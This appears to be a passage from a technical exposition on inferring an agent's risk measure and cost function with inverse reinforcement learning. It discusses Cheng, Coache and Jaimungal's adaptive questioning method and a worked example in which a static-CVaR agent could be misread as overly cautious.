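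The driving study shows the same ambiguity in practice. For one participant, the estimated weight on the penalty for falling too far behind was 0.23 under the risk-neutral model and 0.64 under the risk-sensitive model. The inferred goal therefore depends heavily on what the analyst assumes about risk.

Designers of artificial agents can infer risk attitudes more easily than psychologists can, because they wrote the reward function and can often measure the true probabilities. If the agent uses those rewards, only its risk measure is unknown. But a trained network may have learned to value something else, in which case its behaviour could be explained by either different values or a different risk measure.

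Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023), in *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, reduce the ambiguity by choosing each question based on earlier answers. They start from a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a cost function and a risk measure, and design environments in which the candidates would act differently. If costs take only two values, no environment can distinguish the candidates, because they all pick the option with the lowest chance of the higher cost. If costs take at least three values and some technical conditions hold, they prove that for any two candidates there is an environment that distinguishes them. The same holds in multi-step problems when each candidate also has its own discount factor.

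After N questions, their method gives candidate ℓ a weight proportional to

exp( −k Σ regret of the agent's answer under ℓ ),

where the regret is how much worse the agent's answer is than the candidate's best one, and k controls how fast the weights move. They prove that randomly designed questions eventually concentrate all the weight on the true candidate. In simulations with 36 candidates, three states and two actions, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds, which is far too many for a human client. Questions chosen to separate the leading candidates worked much faster. If costs are known and only the risk measure is in doubt, Cheng and colleagues show that one question with enough outcomes and options can identify it among any finite number of candidates.

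Their simulated agents always chose optimally, and the true candidate was usually on the list. When it wasn't, the adaptive methods returned the nearest candidate as the answer. This seriously limits their use for detecting a mismatch, because all three inverse methods assume that the agent evaluates multi-step problems with a nested measure. A static agent with α = 0.7 takes a2 in s1. An analyst who considers only nested CVaR would have to infer a risk level of at most 0.6 from that choice, and would report that the agent is too cautious even though it is doing what its designer specified.

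Adding static candidates to the list would avoid this particular mistake. The existence theorems don't cover them, but the weighting rule still applies because it uses only each candidate's regret. In the two-state example, with rewards rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the k = 4 of the simulations, an agent that takes a1 has a regret of 0.067 under static CVaR at α = 0.7 and none under nested CVaR. Starting from even odds, one choice of a1 raises the weight of the nested candidate to 57%, and ten raise it to about 94%. The weights change slowly because the rule allows for mistakes by the agent. An analyst who was sure that the agent never errs could rule out the static candidate after the first choice.
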